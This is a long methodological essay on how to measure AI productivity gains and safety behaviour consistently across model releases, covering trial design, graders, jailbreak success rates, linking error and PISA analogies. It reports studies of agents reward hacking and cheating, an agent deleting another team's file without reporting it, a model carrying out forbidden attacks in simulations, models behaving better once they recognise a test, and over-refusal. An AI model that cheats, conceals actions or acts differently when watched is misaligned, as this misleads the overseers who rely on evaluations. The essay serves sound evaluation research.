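In a note on how people reallocate their time, METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of what AI adds: the speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. The third usually lies between the first two.

METR's example is an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day instead of four of each. The old workload would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a speed-up of 33%. The new workload takes eight hours with AI and would take twelve without it, a speed-up of 50%. To measure value, METR multiplies the number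 of documents by the number of pull requests and takes the square root.

| What AI does to pull requests | Speed-up on old tasks | Increase in value | Speed-up on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 hour to 30 minutes | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| From 5 hours to 1 hour | 67% | 124% | 200% |

An evaluator who measured the old tasks in one round and the new tasks in the next would see the speed-up rise from 33% to 50%, although neither the engineer nor the model had improved. The gap between the two figures grows as AI gets better at particular tasks, because people do more of the work that AI has made faster. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that is worth doing only because AI has made it faster.

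The ordering of the three measures holds only if people know where AI helps and choose their work accordingly. The developers in the first trial thought AI saved them time when it actually slowed them down, so the ordering may not hold in practice.

Self-reports fit the idea that gains in speed overstate gains in value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. On three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. On one of these questions, respondents put the figure at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026.

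That rise is weak evidence of improvement, because respondents gave both figures in the same survey and recalled the earlier one from memory. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how much the developers in the first trial had overestimated their own gains. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether their forecasts for 2027 match what they report then.

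### Comparing the remedies

No single design solves all of these problems.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks | People cannot hold back tasks or switch to others | Whether the tasks resemble real work |
| Assignment by person | The coin flip no longer affects which tasks people submit | Who agrees to take part, and differences between people |
| Task versions in rotated order | A difference in difficulty between versions | Why the people improved |
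| Difficulty rated before assignment | Chance differences between the tasks done with and without AI | Tasks that people never submitted |
| A later test without AI | Whether people can do more on their own | How well they work with AI |

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which everyone worked on the same task, speeding up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI, and gave them eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

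This comparison isolates an improvement in the model, but a single task cannot show how much the new model helps in general. The figure also depends on how quickly results improve during the session. If the last hours add little, a small lead in quality translates into a large saving of time.

Assigning each person to work either always with AI or always without it removes the reason to hold back particular tasks. METR notes that this worsens the problem of people refusing to take part, since some would have to give up AI completely. It also makes the estimate noisier, because the evaluator can no longer compare the same person's work with and without AI. Suppose developers' average times differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms, so that a developer one standard deviation slower than typical takes about 65% longer. Comparing 28 developers with 29 others then has a standard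 error of about 13%, however many tasks each one does. Measuring everyone's speed before the trial would reduce that error.

Reversing the order of two test versions for half the participants separates changes in the participants from differences in difficulty between the versions. A random half take version A in spring and version B in autumn, and the rest take B first.

| | Spring | Autumn | Change |
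|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60% | 58% | −2 |
| B, then A | 50% | 68% | +18 |

Averaged across the two test orders, participants improved by 8 points, and version A is 10 points easier than version B. If everyone had taken A first, the improvement would have looked like a 2-point decline. The calculation assumes that practice on A helps people on B as much as practice on B helps them on A. If participants also switched to a newer model between the tests, the 8 points include the new model's contribution.

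### Skill alone and skill with AI

People may also get better at working with AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, use item response theory to measure this skill. They analysed 667 people's answers to 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants first worked alone and then with an older model, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. From the answers, Riedl and Weidmann estimated a difficulty for each question and two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI.

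After adjustment for difficulty, people were 24 percentage points more likely to answer correctly with GPT-4o and 16 points more likely with Llama. Among people with six solo answers, ability alone and ability with AI correlated at 0.64 (interval 0.48 to 0.79). Even at 0.79, a linear relationship with ability alone would leave 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained, so the best person without AI is not always the best with it. Everyone worked alone first, so practice could have contributed to the gains, but an analysis that estimated practice and fatigue separately gave similar results.

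The data show that people differed in this skill at one time, but they don't show whether anyone improved. To measure improvement, an evaluator would have to retest the same people with the same model. Switching models could mislead, as suggested by a second dataset in the paper, in which people saw fixed AI advice that they could not discuss. They varied widely in how readily they followed it, and on every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people working alone. Someone who always follows the advice would therefore seem to become a better partner as soon as the model became more accurate.

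### Testing people without AI

People's scores while using AI can be a poor guide to what they have learned. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), who gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. Those students did 48% better than the control group while using the model, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a tutor that guided students through the work largely avoided this harm, so the effect depends on the kind of help.

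*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. The researchers randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that would provide a solution if they just typed "answer?". They then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. People who had used AI did worse and gave up sooner. Because the problems were identical, a difference in difficulty can't explain the result. But there were only three problems, and they came right after the assistant's unexpected removal, so some of the harm may come from the disruption rather than weaker skills.

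The evidence does not always point to harm. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game in which they tried to hold as many discs as possible. AI clearly improved their results while they had it. In later rounds without AI, they held 0.25 more discs per game than people who had never had help (interval −0.58 to +1.09), so the experiment detected neither a benefit nor a loss. Among 97 participants, those who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31). Weaker players may have relied more on the AI, or those who relied on it may have learned less. Either way, an employer who used assisted scores to identify the people best able to work alone would tend to choose the wrong ones.

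A control group is essential because people also learn from ordinary practice. Suppose people who practise with AI rise from 50% to 56% on an unaided test, while people who practise without it rise from 50% to 60%. Those who used AI have learned something, but they would probably have learned more without it.

Without a control group, a change in difficulty can also look like a loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites an observational study of colonoscopies at several centres. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill, but the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

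The paper argues for a delayed test without AI, because an immediate test cannot show what people retain. The evaluator should use new tasks of known difficulty and rotate the order of the test versions. The evaluator should also record who refuses the test, because the people who depend most on AI may be the least willing to work without it.

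## Tracking safety and alignment behaviour across model releases

Safety evaluators also compare rounds of testing, but they mostly measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. They may count how often an agent cheats on a coding task or a chatbot helps with a harmful request. If the rate falls from one release to the next, the new model may be better behaved, the new test may put less pressure on it to misbehave, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved better because of it.

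### Difficulty as temptation

In a test of behaviour, a hard item is a situation that tempts or pressures most models into misbehaving. If good behaviour counts as success, the Rasch formula stays the same:

logit P(good behaviour) = θ − b

Here θ is the model's resistance and b is the strength of the temptation. A model with a resistance of 2 misbehaves 12% of the time at a temptation of 0 and 73% of the time at a temptation of 3. An evaluator who replaces strong temptations with mild ones will therefore see less misconduct from the same model.

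Small changes to a situation can make misbehaviour much more tempting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models on reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automated check). Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem with no teammates' submissions to look at, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record, a difference of 1.6 logits. Evaluators therefore need to keep both the task and the agent's history the same in both rounds of testing.

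Many tendencies can also be too strong or too weak, whereas more skill is almost always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two logistic curves:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, σ turns a logit into a probability, a sets how steep the curves are, and A scales the peak to 1. In one of their examples, a model that prefers red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

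Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 set each item's limits from written rubrics, so the limits do not depend on which models take the test. This would help evaluators who replace scenarios between rounds, provided GPT-4.1's judgements are right. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and including the models' capabilities improved the predictions. However, the researchers had deliberately pushed the models' tendencies in one direction or the other, so the evidence is weaker for models' default tendencies. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides rubrics and annotated items in the same format for several tendencies.

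### Why one safety score can mislead

A model can be too ready to refuse. One that refuses everything passes every test of harmful requests but is useless. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones in their IRT fits to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Models that did well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, a similar benchmark (correlation 0.89), but they tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77).

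One dimension explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities across benchmarks, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01). An average safety score could therefore rise because a new model refuses more, even if its truthfulness stays the same and it becomes less helpful with harmless requests.

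The names of the dimensions are less certain than the finding that one number is not enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three dimensions. The two benchmarks that define contextual harm are also the only two that grade answers by string matching, so that dimension may partly reflect the grading method.

The fit also allows much shorter tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed test of 25 questions for each dimension, 75 in all, which is under 2% of the full set. They checked the tests on models left out of the fit.

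| Dimension | Rank correlation with the full set, chosen questions | Same, random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing the questions helped a lot for truthfulness but only a little for the other two, so a random sample gives much of the saving. Very short adaptive tests did better. With about ten questions, they estimated scores on three of the benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions did. With 50 questions, random samples did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

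A short test makes it practical to check a model every week or after every change to its settings. But it has the same faults as the full benchmark, which may not predict behaviour in real use. The main limit for tracking is that the question values come from existing models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future models will need their own calibration.

### When attack success rates are comparable

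Evaluators often measure a model's safeguards by applying a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse) to a set of harmful requests. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which the jailbreak works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. For a comparison to be sound, the two rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. In practice, both evaluations need the same definition of success, population of requests and rule for counting attempts, as well as a grader that is accurate for both models.

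The rule for attempts can change the rate enormously. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 40%

If an evaluator counts the best of ten attempts in one round and a single attempt in the next, the reported success rate could fall from 40% to 5% even though the model hasn't changed. No fixed formula converts one rate to the other, because the relationship depends on how the successes are spread across the requests.

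| How an average of 5% arises | One attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 40% |
| A quarter of requests succeed 20% of the time, the rest never | 5% | 22% |
| One request in twenty always succeeds, the rest never | 5% | 5% |

Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they varied how randomly a model chooses its words. Over most of the range, the single-attempt rate stayed at about 20%, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose with the randomness. Changing the default randomness between rounds could therefore make a model look less safe when scored on the best of 49 attempts but unchanged when scored on a single attempt.

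Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. The new method picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the older one produced a single response. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from those two figures.

A safety test can also include requests that aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a study by Chu and colleagues. Only one clearly broke the policy they were meant to test, seven were borderline and two were harmless. If an evaluator replaced the harmless requests before the next round, the attack success rate would probably fall, because models have good reason to answer harmless questions.

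In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues showed that changing the procedure can reverse a ranking. They tested two attack methods on the same model and the same 50 requests.

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedures | 32% | 64% |
| At most five responses each | 66% | 16% |

The number of responses rose from one to five for the first method and fell from as many as 25 to five for the second. The second method also went from five separate searches to one, so the experiment cannot show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses alone. The model was small and old by current standards, but an evaluator who changed procedures this way between rounds could easily conclude that a defence had stopped one attack and failed against the other.

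### When the grader changes

Nguyen and colleagues also compared graders. They gave one model each of the 50 requests 100 times, without a jailbreak, and counted a request as successful if the grading procedure found a harmful answer in the 100 responses.

| Grader | Successful requests |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching, which looks for phrases of refusal | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 50% |
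| One researcher's informal review | about 42% |

The gap was even wider for an attack that relies on translation, which had a success rate of 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with the language model. When Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from one of the target models, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. These responses contained no refusal but did not help with anything harmful.

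These differences are between graders at one time. There seem to be no direct measurements of how much a safety grader drifts between rounds. When Artificial Analysis replaced its graders for capability tests, most scores moved by less than a point. A safety grader's drift could be similarly small, or it could be as large as the gaps in the table if someone replaces keyword matching with a language model.

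The simplest remedy is to regrade the old transcripts with the new grader. For example, the old grader may have flagged 20% of the round 1 transcripts, and the new grader 12% of those from round 2. If the new grader flags only 14% of the round 1 transcripts, the change of grader accounts for 6 points of the 8-point drop and the model for 2. The new grader is then an estimated 0.43 logits more lenient than the old one. When an evaluation uses several graders, they can all grade a shared set of transcripts, and the evaluator can then estimate each grader's severity together with the models' tendencies. Regrading the same transcripts in every round also shows whether a grader has changed while keeping the same name.

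Using a single severity value means assuming that the grader treats all models alike. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally unsafe systems and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate of attacks | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers that the grader catches | 76% | 90% |
| Safe answers that it wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
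| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

This can happen in practice. Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of giving safe answers, and two different graders often marked them as harmful. Regrading old transcripts would not reveal such an error if only the new model writes that way. People therefore need to label a sample of each model's answers, so that the evaluator can estimate the grader's error rates for that model and correct the result:

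true rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For system B, this gives (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 50%. The correction is especially important when misconduct is rare. With a catch rate of 90% and a false-flag rate of 2%, a true rate of 1% produces a measured rate of 2.9%, and a true rate of 0.1% produces 2.1%, so a tenfold fall in the true rate would reduce the measured rate by only about a quarter.

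Some tests don't need a judging model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted opportunities to cheat in a benchmark of computer tasks so that software can detect whether an agent used them. This check works the same way in every round, but it detects only the planted cheats, so a newer agent that found a different shortcut could appear honest.

### When the model recognises the test

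A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. If newer models recognise more tests, this is a kind of item drift. Checks for differential item functioning will not detect the drift if it affects every scenario equally.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured recognition in two successive Claude models, as Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.

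| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being in a test without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Developers usually search a model's reasoning for spontaneous mentions of being tested. By that measure, recognition fell by about four-fifths, while the model's ability to identify tests when asked afterwards almost quadrupled. Neither measure is ideal, partly because asking may lead the model to think of a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, compares spontaneous mentions in safety tests with those in ordinary use. The rates were similar except in jailbreak tests, but the report warns that a lack of mentions does not show that the model is unaware.

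It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues, in which adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

A rough calculation shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose both Claude models misbehave in 20% of the situations they think are real and never in those they recognise as tests, and that their answers afterwards show which they recognised. The measured rate would be 17.5% for Opus 4.5 and 10.9% for Opus 4.6, a fall of more than a third with no change in how often the models misbehave when they think a situation is real. This is close to a worst case, since models probably still misbehave in some situations they recognise as tests.

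Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much a model can deliberately change its results. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The models' estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 logits, enough to raise the chance of a safe answer from 50% to 84% on an item with a discrimination of 1. This increase includes the effect of the instruction to be cautious, so it does not measure how models behave when they notice a test on their own.

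One method for detecting extra caution in tests looks for improbable patterns, such as a model that fails easy items and passes hard ones. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 90% of the runs in which models were extra cautious only about their weakest category of harm, but only 35% of those in which they were cautious throughout. Comparing a model's ability with its own earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs with caution throughout. However, a new release has no earlier estimate, so a model that is uniformly more cautious in tests looks just like a safer model.

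Methods that read a model's internal activity cannot yet reliably detect when it has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a marker to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried several methods of predicting the marker from the model's internal activity, and none was reliable.

Evaluators can at least make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's staff working with a coding agent as a baseline for real use. This helps to separate clues in the task that suggest a test from clues in the software environment, which evaluators can remove. Clues in the task may be unavoidable, because many of the most serious risks arise in high-stakes tasks that companies probably do not yet give to models, so a model given one could reasonably suspect a test.

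### Keeping a fixed set and a new set

A private, fixed set of scenarios keeps results comparable with earlier rounds, while new scenarios can reveal new kinds of misconduct. An evaluator can use both by running reference models on the two sets in each round.

| | Fixed set | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, rerun | 20% | 35% |
| New model | 8% | 30% |

If the evaluator had replaced the fixed set, misconduct would seem to have risen from 20% to 30%. Rerunning the old model shows that the new scenarios are more tempting and that the new model does better on both sets, by about 1.1 logits on the fixed set but only 0.2 on the new scenarios. Training may have targeted the older kinds of misconduct, or the new model may recognise the older scenarios more easily. Averaging the two sets would hide this gap, so the evaluator should report the two trends separately.

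To check whether newer models recognise test scenarios, the evaluator can write some new scenarios in two versions, with the same temptation in a realistic setting and in an obviously artificial one. If newer models behave better than older ones only in the artificial version, recognition probably explains part of the improvement on older tests.

As with capability items, the evaluator should not pick new scenarios because a particular model misbehaved in them. The evaluator can avoid this by finalizing the list before running any models.

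For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI ran Astra and two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, on a new test made up of simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than either older model. A harder test cannot explain the difference, because all three models faced the same simulations. A difference in skill might explain some of it, since a weaker model may attempt an attack and fail. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity in Astra, so the result describes the model rather than the product customers use.

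Reference models can change too. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, has been rerunning the same 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers October and early November. Most scores hardly moved, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That model would have been a poor reference for over-refusal. Recording both refused hazardous prompts and answered harmless ones helps show which behaviour changed.

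### Gray Swan's public tracker

The safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, in December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The misuse benchmarks give the chance that a safeguard fails in a single attempt, which avoids confusion over the number of attempts.

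The cheating benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and did not report the deletion.

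| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If all the models faced the same version of the scenarios, the large gaps are good evidence that some agents cheat much more than others in situations like these. The gap between Astra and Sol means little, because one unusual scenario could decide which model ranks first. A model that cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, also averages 0.8%. Results for each scenario would show whether a model with a low average is honest in general or still cheats in a few scenarios.

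The figures do not yet form a trend. Google released Hydrogen and Neon six days apart, and their rates differ by more than 10 points, so a trend line by release date would mostly reflect which kinds of model came out when. To measure progress, readers would have to compare successive versions of the same kind of model on the same scenarios. The benchmarks also change. By December, the tracker had results for version 2.0 of a test of hidden instructions, and these can be compared with results from an earlier version only through models tested on both.

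Gray Swan also collects attacks through public contests. In November's contest, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. A lower rate in the next contest could mean safer models, less skilled participants or different targets. Gray Swan could separate these causes by including a few old open-weight models in every contest and replaying a fixed set of saved attacks against each new release. The replayed attacks would show only whether developers have fixed known weaknesses, since attackers adapt to each new model.

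Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the broader claim that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is plausible, but it extrapolates from mild temptations to strong ones. Taking a low cheating rate as reassurance is riskier, because a low rate under mild temptation may be weak evidence of how a model behaves under strong temptation. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone, but most cheated once they had seen a teammate get away with it.

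## Reporting a change with its uncertainty

A fall in a cheating rate or a rise in ability means little unless readers know how much of it could be due to chance. The estimate would have been different with other items, another run of the same model, different models used to estimate difficulty, or other anchors. Each of these sources of error needs a different remedy.

| Source of error | What reduces it |
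|---|---|
| Which items are in the test | More items |
| Chance in each run | More runs per item |
| Estimated difficulties | More models with results on those items |
| Which anchors connect the rounds | More anchors |

Which sources of error matter depends on the claim. Most claims are about a wider kind of work than the test itself, such as coding, so the choice of tasks adds error. It adds none if the claim covers only the 400 tasks in a test.

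### Comparing models on the same items

Suppose an old and a new model each try the same 400 items once and solve 60% and 64% of them. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives the 4-point gain a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% interval from −2.7 to 10.7. But many items are easy for both models or hard for both, and this shared variation cancels if the evaluator compares the models item by item. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for such a paired comparison:

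SE = √(variance of the item differences ÷ number of items)

An item's difference is 1 if only the new model solved it, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. If the new model solved 32 items that the old one failed and failed 16 that the old one solved, the standard error is 1.7 points. The interval now runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points, which excludes zero.

Related items widen it again, for example if the 400 items are questions about 80 documents, five for each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) corrects for this by adding a term to the ordinary standard error:

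clustered SE = √(ordinary SE² + S ÷ n²)

Here n is the number of items. To find S, the evaluator takes every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster, multiplies the two items' deviations from the overall mean, and adds the products. If the item differences within a document correlate at 0.25, the standard error rises from 1.7 to 2.4 points, and the interval becomes −0.8 to 8.8.

Repeated runs of one item also form a cluster, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, treats them that way. Ten runs of each model on 400 unrelated items give 4,000 pairs of answers but only 400 items. If the choice of items accounts for 60% of the variance, ten runs reduce the standard error from 1.7 to 1.4 points. Treating all 4,000 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points.

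Scores also depend on how the questions are worded. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) compared small open models' scores on original and reworded questions. The scores differed systematically in 38 of 56 comparisons, by up to 15 points in either direction. The direction varied between models, so even if both rounds use the same wording, it may suit the old model and not the new one. The evaluator can instead use several wordings of each question and treat them as a cluster.

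Published intervals are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. Correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### Linking error

Linking error is the uncertainty that the choice of connecting items or models adds to a comparison between rounds. In the earlier example, the old model had an ability of 1.5 in round 1, and the new model had 1.1 on round 2's scale. Suppose the five anchors look easier in round 2 by 0.4, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0 logits. The mean shift is 0.7, so the new model moves to 1.8 and the gain is 0.30. The gain would have been 0.10 with only the first three anchors and 0.50 with only the last three.

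If the anchors are a random sample of the items that could have been used as anchors, the linking error is the standard deviation of their shifts divided by the square root of the number of anchors. Here that is 0.3 ÷ √5, or 0.134.

Testing more models does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of anchors. With 15 models in each round, noise in the estimated difficulties would raise the error of the mean shift to about 0.35. More models could remove that noise, but the anchors really did change by different amounts, perhaps because some topics became more common in training data. With a thousand more models, we would only know the five shifts of 0.4, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0 more precisely. The error would not fall below 0.134, because a different set of five anchors would have shifted by different amounts.

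### How PISA adds linking error

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests samples of 15-year-olds in dozens of countries, usually every three years. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that runs it, includes linking error whenever it compares average scores between years. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives the formula:

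SE of the change = √(SE in the first year² + SE in the second year² + linking error²)

The linking error for comparisons between 2015 and 2018 was 3.93 points in reading, 2.33 in mathematics and 1.51 in science. The table shows its effect for a country whose average has a standard error of 2.5 points in each year.

| | Linking error | SE of the change | Change needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
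| Ignoring linking error | | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Science | 1.51 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| Mathematics | 2.33 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Reading | 3.93 | 5.3 | 10.4 |

Even a country that tested every 15-year-old in both years would need a change of 7.7 points in reading.

The OECD calculated these errors from country averages rather than from the spread of the anchors. It recomputed each country's average from the same old results on the 2018 scale, then measured how much the differences between the original and new averages varied between countries. An AI evaluator can do something similar by re-estimating round 1's abilities from the saved responses with round 2's item values.

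PISA assumes that linking error shifts all scores in a round by the same amount, so the error doesn't affect gaps between scores within that round. The OECD therefore leaves it out of the standard errors for gender gaps. An AI evaluator can likewise leave it out when comparing two models tested in the same round.

Scotland's average PISA science score rose from 483 in 2022 to 491 in 2025. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* reports that this change was not significant. The Scottish Government also advises treating a change as genuine only if it is significant with linking error included. England's score rose from 503 to 516, which was significant according to the UK government's *PISA 2025 national report for England*. These two results do not establish that England improved more than Scotland. Testing that would require comparing the two rises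 directly. They differ by 5 points, and most of the linking error would cancel in the comparison because both countries' scores are on the same scale.

### An error budget for a gain of 0.30 logits

Suppose the gain of 0.30 has a sampling error of 0.10, which combines the error from the choice of items, the runs and the estimated difficulties. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared sampling error and the squared linking error.

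| Anchors | Sampling error | Linking error | Total error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking error ignored | 0.10 | | 0.100 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.167 | −0.03 to 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.111 | 0.08 to 0.52 |

With five anchors, linking error makes up 64% of the total variance. Halving the sampling error would reduce the total error only from 0.167 to 0.143, while using 40 anchors would reduce it to 0.111. Large school surveys reuse many more items than that. The international tests TIMSS and PIRLS are designed to share 60% of their items with the next assessment, according to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*.

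These intervals treat the standard deviation of 0.3 as known. If the evaluator estimated it from the same five anchors, the first interval widens to about −0.07 to 0.67. If the 40 anchors come in eight groups of five, and all the anchors in a group shift by the same amount, they provide only as much information as eight independent anchors, and the interval for 40 anchors becomes 0.01 to 0.59. No version of the formula detects a leak that affects every anchor equally, because the anchors then all shift by the same amount and the linking error looks small.

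Adding the squares also assumes that the two errors are independent, but they may not be, because the models' answers to the anchors affect both their estimated abilities and the shift between rounds. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* warns that assuming independence misstates the uncertainty. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.3, the total with five anchors would be 0.19 instead of 0.167. A safer method is to repeat the whole analysis many times, resampling the items and anchors in their clusters, and to use the spread of the resulting gains as the uncertainty.

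### Naming the base of a split

When the task mix changes, the evaluator may also want to report how many points came from the model and how many from the tasks. In the two-mix example, the model's part was 5.8 points on the old mix and 7.9 on the new one. More data would not close that gap, because the two figures measure the new model's improvement on different mixes of work. Their average, about 6.9, describes neither mix. The report should therefore say "7.9 points on the new mix", not just "7.9 points", and preferably give the old-mix figure too. If one mix is closer to real use, its figure is the better headline.

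### Sensitivity checks

An interval covers the uncertainty within one analysis but not the uncertainty from the choices behind it, so the evaluator should repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices.

| Check | What the evaluator changes |
|---|---|
| Other anchors | Leaves out one anchor at a time, then one topic at a time |
| Other scales | Uses another statistical model or linking method, and compares logits with percentage points |
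| One benchmark fewer | Refits a combined index without each benchmark in turn |
| One developer fewer | Refits without each developer's models in turn |
| Another starting point | Measures the gain from an earlier round |

In the five-anchor example, leaving out one anchor at a time gives gains between 0.225 and 0.375, so no single anchor is responsible for the result. The choice of linking method can matter more; Robitzsch found, using PISA data, that countries' averages can be sensitive to it.

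Whether a change is statistically significant can depend on the starting point. England's science score of 516 in 2025 was significantly higher than its 2022 score, but not significantly different from its scores of 507 in 2018 or 512 in 2015. Similarly, an AI developer can make a release look impressive by comparing it with an unusually weak predecessor.

Averages should also be compared over the same group. The OECD's science average for 2025 was 482 across all 38 members, but 484 across the 35 countries that the UK government's report uses for trends. Those 35 averaged 487 in 2022, so their average fell by 3 points, which was not significant. Comparing 482 with 487 would make the fall look like 5 points. The average score on an AI leaderboard can also shift when models join or leave.

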